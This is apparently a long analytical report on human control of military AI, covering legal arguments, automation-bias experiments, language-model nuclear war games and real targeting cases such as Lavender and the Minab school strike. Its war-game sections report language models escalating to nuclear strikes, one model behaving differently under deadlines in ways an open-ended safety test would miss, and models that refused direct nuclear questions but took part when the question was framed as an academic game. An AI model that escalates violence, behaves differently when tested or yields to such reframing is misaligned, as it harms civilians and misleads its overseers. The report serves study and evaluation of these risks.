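Suppose this danger of accidental war is great enough to lower each side's score from 2 to 0 when both drop human approval. If B drops approval, A now does better by keeping it, because A scores 1 for being slower instead of 0. Each side would still be tempted to drop approval if it expected the other to keep it, so the pressure to compete remains, but a country would not always have to match a faster rival.

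Nobody knows how likely a flash war is. Human commanders also misread warnings and start wars, and a well-designed system might hold fire when a nervous officer would not. Anderson and Waxman oppose a ban, but they list "unintended and unpredicted interactions" between automated systems among the risks. Requiring approval for every shot at an incoming missile would reduce that risk but could weaken the defense against missiles. A navy could instead let its ships defend themselves automatically and require a person to approve any strike on the launcher. In the strait, that rule would have stopped the chain of events at the third step.

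### Whether existing law is enough

Schmitt argues that a new ban is unnecessary because weapons that cannot meet the existing legal standards are already illegal. He distinguishes an unlawful weapon from the unlawful use of a lawful one. Biological weapons are unlawful even against soldiers, whereas a rifle is a lawful weapon that can be used unlawfully, for example to shoot a civilian. Iraq's inaccurate Scud missiles in the 1990–91 Gulf War were lawful against troops in open desert, but launching them at cities was a crime.

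On this reasoning, even an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian can be lawful when used against a tank formation in a remote desert. A weapon designed to attack people in cities must be able to make that distinction, and if it can't, the weapon itself is illegal. Such a weapon would fail this test today, so it is already illegal without any new treaty. A ban on all autonomous weapons would also prohibit the one used against tanks in the desert, and any future weapon that might spare civilians.

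Anderson and Waxman put more weight on legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has also long carried out such reviews, and its lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand the duty of distinction and define autonomous weapons too broadly. Russia's delegate, who sees "big advantages" in these weapons, told a CCW meeting in September 2026 that no new restrictions were necessary, according to a United Nations transcript.

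These are good arguments against a total ban, but they do not show that people can give up control. Schmitt says that a weapon unable to recognise civilians must be prevented from entering areas where they live, either by its range or by a boundary an operator has programmed. He says a time limit can serve the same purpose. The ICRC asks for similar limits. The law Schmitt considers sufficient therefore already requires considerable human control over where and when such a weapon operates.

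Review by each government is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the government that wants the weapon also judges it, often in secret. States also wrote a treaty on blinding lasers, so it is hard to know whether reviews alone would have kept those weapons out of use. Software updates can also make a weapon quite different from the one the lawyers approved. The American delegate told the same CCW meeting that states needed more time to discuss when and how to review modified systems.

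Schmitt also dismissed robots that "go rogue" as a Hollywood invention. But OpenAI's agents did not need a will of their own to attack Hugging Face, so anyone who reviews a weapon that plans how to reach a goal now has to look for methods its designers never considered.

Obeying the law of war may not be enough to make killing morally acceptable. *Handle With Care* (2023) argues that perfect compliance is compatible with "morally wrongful killing on a massive scale". An army that invades a peaceful neighbour can follow every rule on targeting while it kills thousands of soldiers who are only defending their country. This undercuts the claim that a machine which follows the rules has met every moral objection. It doesn't prove that people must approve each attack, because human soldiers can also kill wrongfully while following the rules.

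Anderson and Waxman's most practical objection to a treaty is that weapons become autonomous in small steps. A scout robot might first point out gunmen to a soldier, who decides whether to fire. A later version fires unless the soldier stops it, and the next needs permission only when it predicts civilian harm above a set level. Negotiators would struggle to agree on which version the treaty should prohibit. They could avoid much of this problem by regulating what the robot may attack, for how long and how close to civilians, whatever its degree of autonomy.

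Anderson and Waxman expect responsible armies to start with hard rules, such as forbidding a weapon to fire if it detects anyone within a set distance of the target. They would let each government choose that distance, guided by standards that develop gradually. Supporters of a treaty instead want governments to agree on binding limits before the weapons are common.

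## Experiments with human supervisors and with AI models

Supporters of human control expect a person to catch at least some of a machine's mistakes, while many opponents expect the person to add delay and new mistakes. Researchers have tested these expectations by giving volunteers a machine adviser that is sometimes wrong. Other researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries during a crisis, with nobody checking the models' decisions.

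### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023; final journal version 2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or an enemy's. They practised five times and learned after each attempt whether they were right. They then completed ten real rounds, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to answer.

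After most answers, a "team member" offered an opinion. Participants read that this adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either extensively tested or still in testing. They could then keep their answer or change it. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI algorithm, the chance of a change depended on how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it. Horowitz and Kahn estimate the chance at 20% for people with the least background in AI, a peak of 25% for those with a roughly average background, and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. An introductory course on AI might therefore make officers more likely to defer to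 its advice, and further study might then make them less likely to, although the experiment compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course.

People who had got every practice round wrong also changed their answer after AI advice more often than those with a perfect score (more than 25% of the time, compared with 18%). Participants who distrusted AI in general paid little attention to whether the algorithm had passed its tests, but those who trusted AI more were noticeably more willing to follow the tested version.

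These figures measure how readily people defer, not how often they are wrong to defer. A participant who drops a wrong answer for the algorithm's correct one has used the algorithm well but still counts as having switched. The task was also very hard for the public. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, close to the 2.5 expected from chance, and someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to advice.

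### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure clearly mistaken deference, they used only the five easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to work out the right answer.

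| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice of any kind | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all the easier rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful, because it leaves out rounds with correct advice and adjusts for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex. By that estimate, cadets were less than half as likely as similar civilians to be led into a mistake by the algorithm's advice. Cadets were also rightly more influenced by well-tested advisers, changing their answers nearly twice as often for them as for advisers still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference.

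The fourth row covers the opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* made this kind of error with their ship's computers. Kahn and colleagues found almost no difference in algorithm aversion between cadets and civilians, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to accept good advice.

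That conclusion is less certain than it looks. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people each played five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 45% of them, which gives roughly 1,580 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, many of the people who appear to have rejected good advice may have been right from the start. The estimates of automation bias may have a similar flaw, because a participant whose first answer was wrong, and matched the AI's, would not count as having followed the AI.

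It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Training is a plausible explanation, and the one Kahn and colleagues favour, but they accept that they can't prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. West Point also selects its students carefully, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

The test was easier than real targeting in at least two ways. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven may see a yellow box around a truck before forming any view of it. The advice was also wrong about half the time, so an attentive participant could learn to doubt it. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, reported that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose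 accuracy varies. An analyst who has just confirmed a long run of correct labels is therefore more prone to such errors than the cadets were.

The experiment also could not test for omissions, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. If the software labels the launcher correctly but puts no box around the bus beside it, the analyst has no wrong advice to reject.

Most importantly, the cadets were volunteers who spent about 12 minutes on a survey for a very small amount of course credit. They did not face the exhaustion, pressure from superiors or risk of causing deaths that officers can face in combat. Those conditions could make people trust algorithms either more or less. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people trusted algorithms less as the stakes rose, but a tired officer with a long queue of decisions may have little choice but to trust them more.

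### When a person makes a good machine worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would be at about the 41st percentile of the better party's results.

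A human-AI combination can do worse than the better of the two working alone and still do better than the person alone, so the result is not an argument against giving people AI tools. How the result varied matters more for human control. Adding the AI improved performance where people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person worsened performance where the AI was better.

A human supervisor can make a system less accurate by overruling it at the wrong times. Suppose software classifies vehicles as military or civilian and is right 90% of the time. A supervisor overrules it in one case out of five but has no idea which cases it got wrong. Together they are right in the 72% of cases where the supervisor leaves a correct answer alone, plus the 2% where the supervisor happens to overrule a wrong one. The total is 74%, compared with 90% for the software alone. To be useful, a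 supervisor has to know when to intervene, and general caution is a poor substitute for that knowledge.

This supports part of the case against human approval. If someone built Arkin's robot and it recognised surrender better than soldiers do, requiring a soldier to approve each of its judgements might well make them less accurate. But the finding is an average over many tasks, and a targeting decision involves several tasks. Software may be better at matching a radar signal to a type of launcher, while an officer who knows the district may be better at guessing that a school has reopened. An army could assign each question to whichever answers it better, and still have the officer answer those that the law requires a person to decide.

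### Battle plans by the hundred

The US Air Force has compared people with AI in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second round, held in Las Vegas in 2025, teams had to work out how to strike a set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. Henley (2025) reported for the Air Force that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without it. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

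Quality was less impressive than speed. The Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, only 70% of the recommendations were valid, although a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the AI drew up plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that not all of them would work.

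The third round, in September 2025, produced a much larger gap in quality. Nellis Air Force Base reported that people took around 19 minutes to produce plans and that only 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI systems took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%. However, that figure is for only one of several tools, and the Air Force gave its human planners a complicated scenario involving several services that its training does not usually cover, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) pointed out. Planners with a year's practice on such problems might have done much better. The Air Force also wants these tools and evaluated the experiment itself.

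Even with those reservations, the DASH trials are decent evidence that software can plan a strike faster than officers, and sometimes better. They are much weaker evidence about supervision, because they compare machine plans with human plans and do not measure how well an officer picks out the bad ones. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems come to 300 for each problem. If 70% are valid, 90 of those 300 are invalid, and an officer would need five hours to check all 300 at one minute each. In practice, the officer will look at the few that the software ranks highest, so the ranking deserves at least as much testing as the plans.

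"Valid" also has a narrow meaning here, and a valid plan can still be unlawful. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, said the software took into account risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route.

### When a human check helps

Some simple algebra helps to connect these results to an actual queue of targets. Suppose that software nominates N targets and a share e of them are wrong, perhaps because the "launcher" is a crane. A reviewer catches a share c of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects a share f of the valid ones. The results are:

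- wrong strikes that remain: N × e × (1 − c)
- valid targets lost: N × (1 − e) × f

The numbers in this table are invented. They assume 1,000 nominations and a reviewer who rejects 4% of valid targets.

| Reviewer | Software's error rate (e) | Errors caught (c) | Wrong strikes | Valid targets lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% | none | 50 | 0 |
| Alert | 5% | 80% | 10 | 38 |
| Deferential | 5% | 10% | 45 | 38 |
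| Alert, with better software | 0.5% | 80% | 1 | 40 |

Both staffs formally have a human in the loop, but their reviewers differ in how many wrong strikes they prevent. The alert reviewer prevents 40 wrong strikes and loses 38 valid targets, or about one valid target for each wrong strike prevented. The deferential reviewer also loses 38 valid targets but prevents only five wrong strikes, or nearly eight valid targets for each one prevented.

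The last row shows the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found. When the software improves, the same alert reviewer has only five mistakes to find and catches four, but still rejects about 40 valid targets, or ten for each mistake caught. More generally, a check does more good than harm if one wrong strike is worse than losing (1 − e)f ÷ ec valid targets.

Whether ten lost targets are too many depends on what the targets are. If each is a truck that may turn up again tomorrow, and a wrong strike would hit a bus full of passengers, most people would accept losing the trucks to spare the bus. That trade is harder to accept on a warship, where a lost target is an incoming missile that hits the ship.

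The assumption that both reviewers reject 4% of valid targets favors the alert one. A reviewer who approves nearly everything will probably reject fewer valid targets too. If the deferential reviewer rejected only 0.5% of them, the number lost would fall to about five, for five mistakes prevented. Such a reviewer has little effect, good or bad, and the main danger is that commanders believe somebody has checked the targets.

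An army can change c, which depends partly on how much time reviewers spend on each target. Reviewing 1,000 targets for 20 minutes each takes 333 hours, which would occupy 14 reviewers around the clock for a day. Three reviewers working the same hours would have a little over four minutes per target.

But more time helps only if the reviewer also gets new information. An inflatable launcher that fools the software may also fool an analyst who stares at the same video for an hour. A different sensor, a current map of schools or a call to someone who knows the street can reveal mistakes that the video doesn't show. The cadets' experience suggests another simple measure, having analysts record their own judgement before they see the software's label. Staffs could also measure c directly by slipping known mistakes into the queue, as airports do when they insert pictures of fake weapons into baggage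 scans. Without such a test, a commander cannot tell an alert reviewer from a deferential one, because most targets are valid and both reviewers approve most of them.

### The first war games between language models

Bad advice in a nuclear crisis can kill millions of people, far more than a targeting error. Researchers can't experiment with a real crisis, so they use war games, in which players act out an imaginary conflict. Worries about computers in these games predate chatbots. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, cites a 2021 study in which war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to the use of nuclear weapons.

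*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five off-the-shelf language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in a game where each acted as a military or foreign-policy decision-maker for a fictional nation. The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated to a statistically significant degree early in the game, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear action.

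The study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have been calmer. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human experts who had played the same two-move game about a conflict between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model.

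The number of actions and how aggressive they were also depended on whether the researchers had a model write out a discussion among team members or simply state what the team would do. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange between the players. The models also did not reflect the players' different backgrounds and preferences, which is a serious shortcoming in a tool meant to predict how a particular group of officials would behave.

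The models tested in both studies are now outdated, since their developers have replaced all of them several times, but the method is still used. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts the simulation by Rivera and colleagues to study whether models choose unlawful or harmful targets.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, ran the most detailed recent games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), he had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

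On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models received a description of each option but not its place on the scale.

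After each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action usually gained territory, in proportion to the difference between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game. Both sides also lost forces in the fighting, especially if it was nuclear. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, while the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of a battlefield nuclear strike or higher. In 76%, at least one side at least threatened a strategic nuclear attack. The next table gives the rates for each model across the 14 times it played a side.

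| Highest level reached includes | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The 95% figure, which attracted most of the headlines, may be slightly too high as a measure of nuclear use, because two options above the first battlefield strike on Payne's scale are only threats to attack cities. He reports three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

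Opponents reduced their violence after only 25% of the nuclear-level moves, and after 18% of those at least as severe as a battlefield strike. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. These results make Scharre's "flash war" look more plausible.

Deadlines greatly changed how GPT-5.2 played. In open-ended games it reached the level of nuclear use only 17% of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six games out of eight. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns while its opponent, Gemini, came to discount its threats. On turn 19 it chose several battlefield nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini had predicted a conventional offensive.

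Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint comes from training in which people reward a model for harmless answers, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, that training makes escalation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A safety test that used only open-ended crises would have passed GPT-5.2, even though it behaved very differently under deadlines. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference.

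### How much the rules explain

Three of the 21 games reached all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it in the other two through a rule that Payne added to imitate accidents and misunderstandings. Under this rule, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing each nuclear-level move with one that was one to three steps more extreme. This turned the "strictly limited" strikes of turn 19 into an attack on the enemy's cities.

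Including accidents is reasonable, since orders do go astray, but the game's rule allowed only accidents that made things worse. No accident could cause a missile to fail or a commander to disobey. The models' own choices are therefore better evidence of their behaviour than the final outcomes.

The scoring is a bigger problem, because a player gained territory by being more extreme than the opponent and lost no points for the people killed. The briefings also encouraged escalation. The models read in one that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", and in another that all options had to be considered. A human player who wanted to win this game would probably escalate too, and might regard a concession as a wasted turn.

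Models behaved very differently under the same rules, so the rules do not fully explain the results. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to a strategic nuclear threat within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. An army that switched to another company's model could therefore get different advice in a crisis, even if it kept the same instructions.

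In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Dustin League and William Dawson describe a game they ran in which two nuclear powers had a long-running border dispute. They expected to see similar escalation, but the models kept finding ways to avoid it, both before and after one side, Red, received new battlefield nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear only when League and Dawson gave Red the explicit aim of settling the dispute on its own terms.

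This result challenges the idea that language models tend to choose nuclear weapons whatever the circumstances, but it is less reassuring about military use. Armed forces routinely give their staffs aims, and "settle the dispute on our terms" is a fairly ordinary one. A model that avoids escalation only when it has no particular aim would be of little use to them.

A model's willingness to answer can depend as much on how a question is worded as on what it asks. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in different languages on whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. The researchers had made launching the best move under the game's rules, so a launch suggests that the model followed the incentives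 rather than misread them.

Games like these carry no real stakes, which makes them hard to compare with history. Leaders in the Cuban missile crisis knew that their own families might die. Payne suggests that this kind of fear may be part of the reason nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945, and that software would not have it. He also suggests that people may have avoided nuclear war partly by luck, and that eighty years is a short record. A fairer comparison would have officers and officials play Payne's game under the same rules, though they too would know that nobody was going to die.

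The games also leave out the human leader, whose role in the decision human control is supposed to protect. Payne notes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and several governments have promised to keep those decisions with people. The more likely danger is that a president with ten minutes to respond will follow a confident but bad recommendation. The aircraft experiments gave people a machine adviser, but asked only about the shape of a wing. Neither they nor the nuclear games can show how often a leader would reject a bad recommendation from a language model in a crisis.

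Such games can be used more cautiously, to look for faults in the models themselves. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no war game run with language models should inform military plans or crisis decisions without a safety case, which is a documented, auditable argument that the system is safe for that purpose. One of his worries is that a model may act as both player and referee. It then determines both what a country attempts and what happens as a result, so it can escalate the crisis in either role.

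Matlin would use the games to stress-test any model that might influence a decision. A staff could run one crisis a hundred times with a deadline and a hundred times without, then change the aim, the language or the order of the options. If adding a deadline moves the model's advice from negotiation to nuclear strikes, the staff has a reason not to rely on that advice. A hundred peaceful endings would be weaker evidence that the model is safe, because League and Dawson's games were also peaceful until they changed one instruction.

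## What use in war has shown

Real wars involve an enemy, a chain of command, and deaths when the answer is wrong, all of which the experiments and war games left out. But wars are harder to learn from, because nobody can fight the same war again without the machine and compare the results. For each case, it helps to ask what the machine did, what its users knew, how long they had to decide, what went right or wrong, and how good the evidence is.

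### Three cases from before modern AI

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that the system was new, that ground radar had not confirmed the missiles, and that he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warning.

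Petrov doubted the warning mainly because of what he believed about how a nuclear war would begin, a belief the satellites could not have provided. That is a good argument for keeping a person in such a decision, but the evidence comes largely from the recollections of Petrov and one Soviet general, which became public only years later. Petrov also had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. The outcome may have depended on who was on shift, since Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. He also said he had never been completely sure the warning was false.

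The crew of the USS *Vincennes*, by contrast, misread correct data. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Sailors reported it as a descending F-14 fighter. The US Navy's inquiry found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The captain of a nearby frigate had already judged the aircraft harmless.

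The evidence is unusually good because the ship recorded its sensor data, so investigators could compare it with what the crew remembered. The inquiry also criticised the equipment. The large displays did not show altitude, so a sailor had to read it off a small screen and call it out during a gun battle. The captain had real authority over the missiles, but he based the decision on a false report from his crew.

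During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crew of an American Patriot air-defence battery accepted a computer error and shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen. On 23 March the battery's system classified the jet as a missile diving at its radar. The crew believed they had only seconds to respond and fired in self-defence. The British inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including overly broad criteria in the software, a failure of the Tornado's identification signal, and training that had not taught the crew to spot false alarms.

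Ten days later, another Patriot battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode and launched by itself, killing Nathan White, an American Navy pilot. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

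The same batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, so switching off the automation would have weakened that defense. But real missiles were far rarer than friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile. If the software had mistaken just one flight in 4,000 for a missile, about half of its alarms would have been false.

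### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence used to find suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six anonymous intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

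As the officers described it, the software learned what known militants had in common, such as their phone contacts, how often they changed phones and which chat groups they belonged to. It then scored most of Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled those militants. People chose the score above which someone counted as a target, so they could lengthen the list by lowering that score.

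About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were right. According to the officers, the army then allowed them to adopt the list without examining why the software had chosen each person. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The main check was whether the target was a man, because the groups' armed wings do not recruit women.

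If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. At 20 seconds each, a single officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. But the officers' examples of mistakes included police officers and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, men who shared a name with a militant, and people who had ended up with a militant's old phone. Most of these people would pass if the officer checked only whether they were male.

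On this account, humans had little real control even though a person approved each target. The officers could reject a target but lacked the time and information to know when they should. Automation bias only partly explains this, because the officers said the Israeli procedure allowed them to approve targets without checking them.

Many of the deaths the officers described resulted from policies people had chosen, and even a perfectly accurate list of militants would not have prevented them. The officers said the army was willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. The army also chose to attack men in their homes, and a second program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a targeted man entered his family's home. Hours could pass before the strike, so a bomb sometimes killed the family after the man had left.

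The Israeli military disputes this account. It told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

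The first part of that denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. The Guardian reported that the speaker, an Israeli colonel who led AI work at the signals intelligence service, Unit 8200, described a machine-learning tool that found new suspects by their resemblance to known ones. He said the military had used the tool in 2021, and that people, not the software, made the decisions.

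There is therefore good evidence that such a tool exists. The figures of 37,000 people, 20 seconds and 10% are less well supported, because they come from a few officers who may not have known how other units worked. The officers also said the army stopped checking whether strikes on junior militants had killed the intended person. If so, even the army may not know how often the list was wrong.

### Drones that finish an attack alone in Ukraine

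The pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine usually steers it by live video. The picture often fails in the last few hundred metres, because hills and buildings block the radio signal as the drone descends, or because the enemy is jamming it. The usual remedy is a small computer on board that can complete the attack, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The pilot finds a target, such as a tank, and marks it on the screen.
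2. The software records what the marked object looks like.
3. In each new frame of video, it finds the closest match and steers to keep that object in the centre.
4. If the link fails, the drone continues towards the object until it hits something.

The pilot has still chosen the target. At 100 km/h the drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, so if the link fails at the start of the final run, the pilot's information is at most 18 seconds old when the drone hits. But the tracker can start following the wrong object, for example if the tank passes behind smoke and a tractor comes out on the other side.

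Autonomous guidance appears to make drones much more effective. Kateryna Bondar reported in a 2025 study for CSIS that it raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%, and reduced the number needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. These figures roughly agree, since one hit takes almost seven drones on average at a 15% hit rate and 1.3 at 75%.

Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites a less optimistic Ukrainian drone developer, who says that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets. Both figures could be true if they measure different steps. For example, if the software locked on in half of all attempts and 80% of the locked drones hit, 40% of attempts would succeed. Neither figure comes from a published, independent trial, and companies that sell guidance modules have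 an interest in reporting high success rates.

A hit rate also does not measure whether a strike was lawful. If a pilot mistakes an ambulance for an army truck and the drone follows it accurately, the strike counts as a success. No public data show whether drones with this tracking function hit more or fewer civilians than drones without it.

Public counts cover purchases and deliveries rather than attacks. According to Bondar, about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, or about 0.5%, had AI functions. In 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would supply 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. Orders of this size mean that the function has moved beyond prototypes, but nobody has published how many drones lost their link to the operator and completed an attack alone.

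A better-documented operation took place on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 drones from trucks parked near Russian airfields. The SBU said that some of them lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. Video and satellite images confirm that the attack destroyed several bombers, but they cannot show which drones were flying without a pilot. Conditions also favoured such a weapon, since bombers are military by nature, these were parked in the open, and the planners had months to study the bases.

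There is less evidence of drones that choose their own targets. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out attacks on a small scale without human oversight. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Both claims need independent confirmation because the first comes from a manufacturer and the second from an enemy. A drone's wreckage can show that it carried a computer capable of selecting targets, but it rarely shows whether a person or the software chose the last one.

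### The school in Minab

On the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. Most of the dead were children. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded, while Michigan Public (2026) gave at least 165 killed.

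The fullest account of the cause is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. They describe small failures that added up, rather than one catastrophic decision.

The first mistake was old and had nothing to do with AI. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. One American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main database.

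Maven, which combines more than 150 kinds of data, then helped turn this record into a recommended target. The site was entered with other candidates and appeared on the target list for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing such lists and checking how each target served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in several minutes. That time covers only the preparation of the lists, and no public source reports how long any officer spent on the school.

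According to the officials, some staff at Central Command (Centcom), which ran the attack, relied too much on Maven's AI. It is unclear why they expected the software to flag old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, the staff relied on the software for a check it was not built to perform.

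Officers also had less help from people. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon adopted a programme in 2022 to reduce civilian deaths, partly by mapping where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. The Los Angeles Times reports that Centcom's team for this work shrank from ten people to one, and that nobody on it reviewed the school. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory. The officials do not know whether a review would have caught the mistake.

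Commanders hurried because the plan was to paralyse Iran's forces on the first day, before they could respond. The building had stood for years, so commanders could have delayed the strike until someone had looked at a recent photograph, though they would have lost some surprise.

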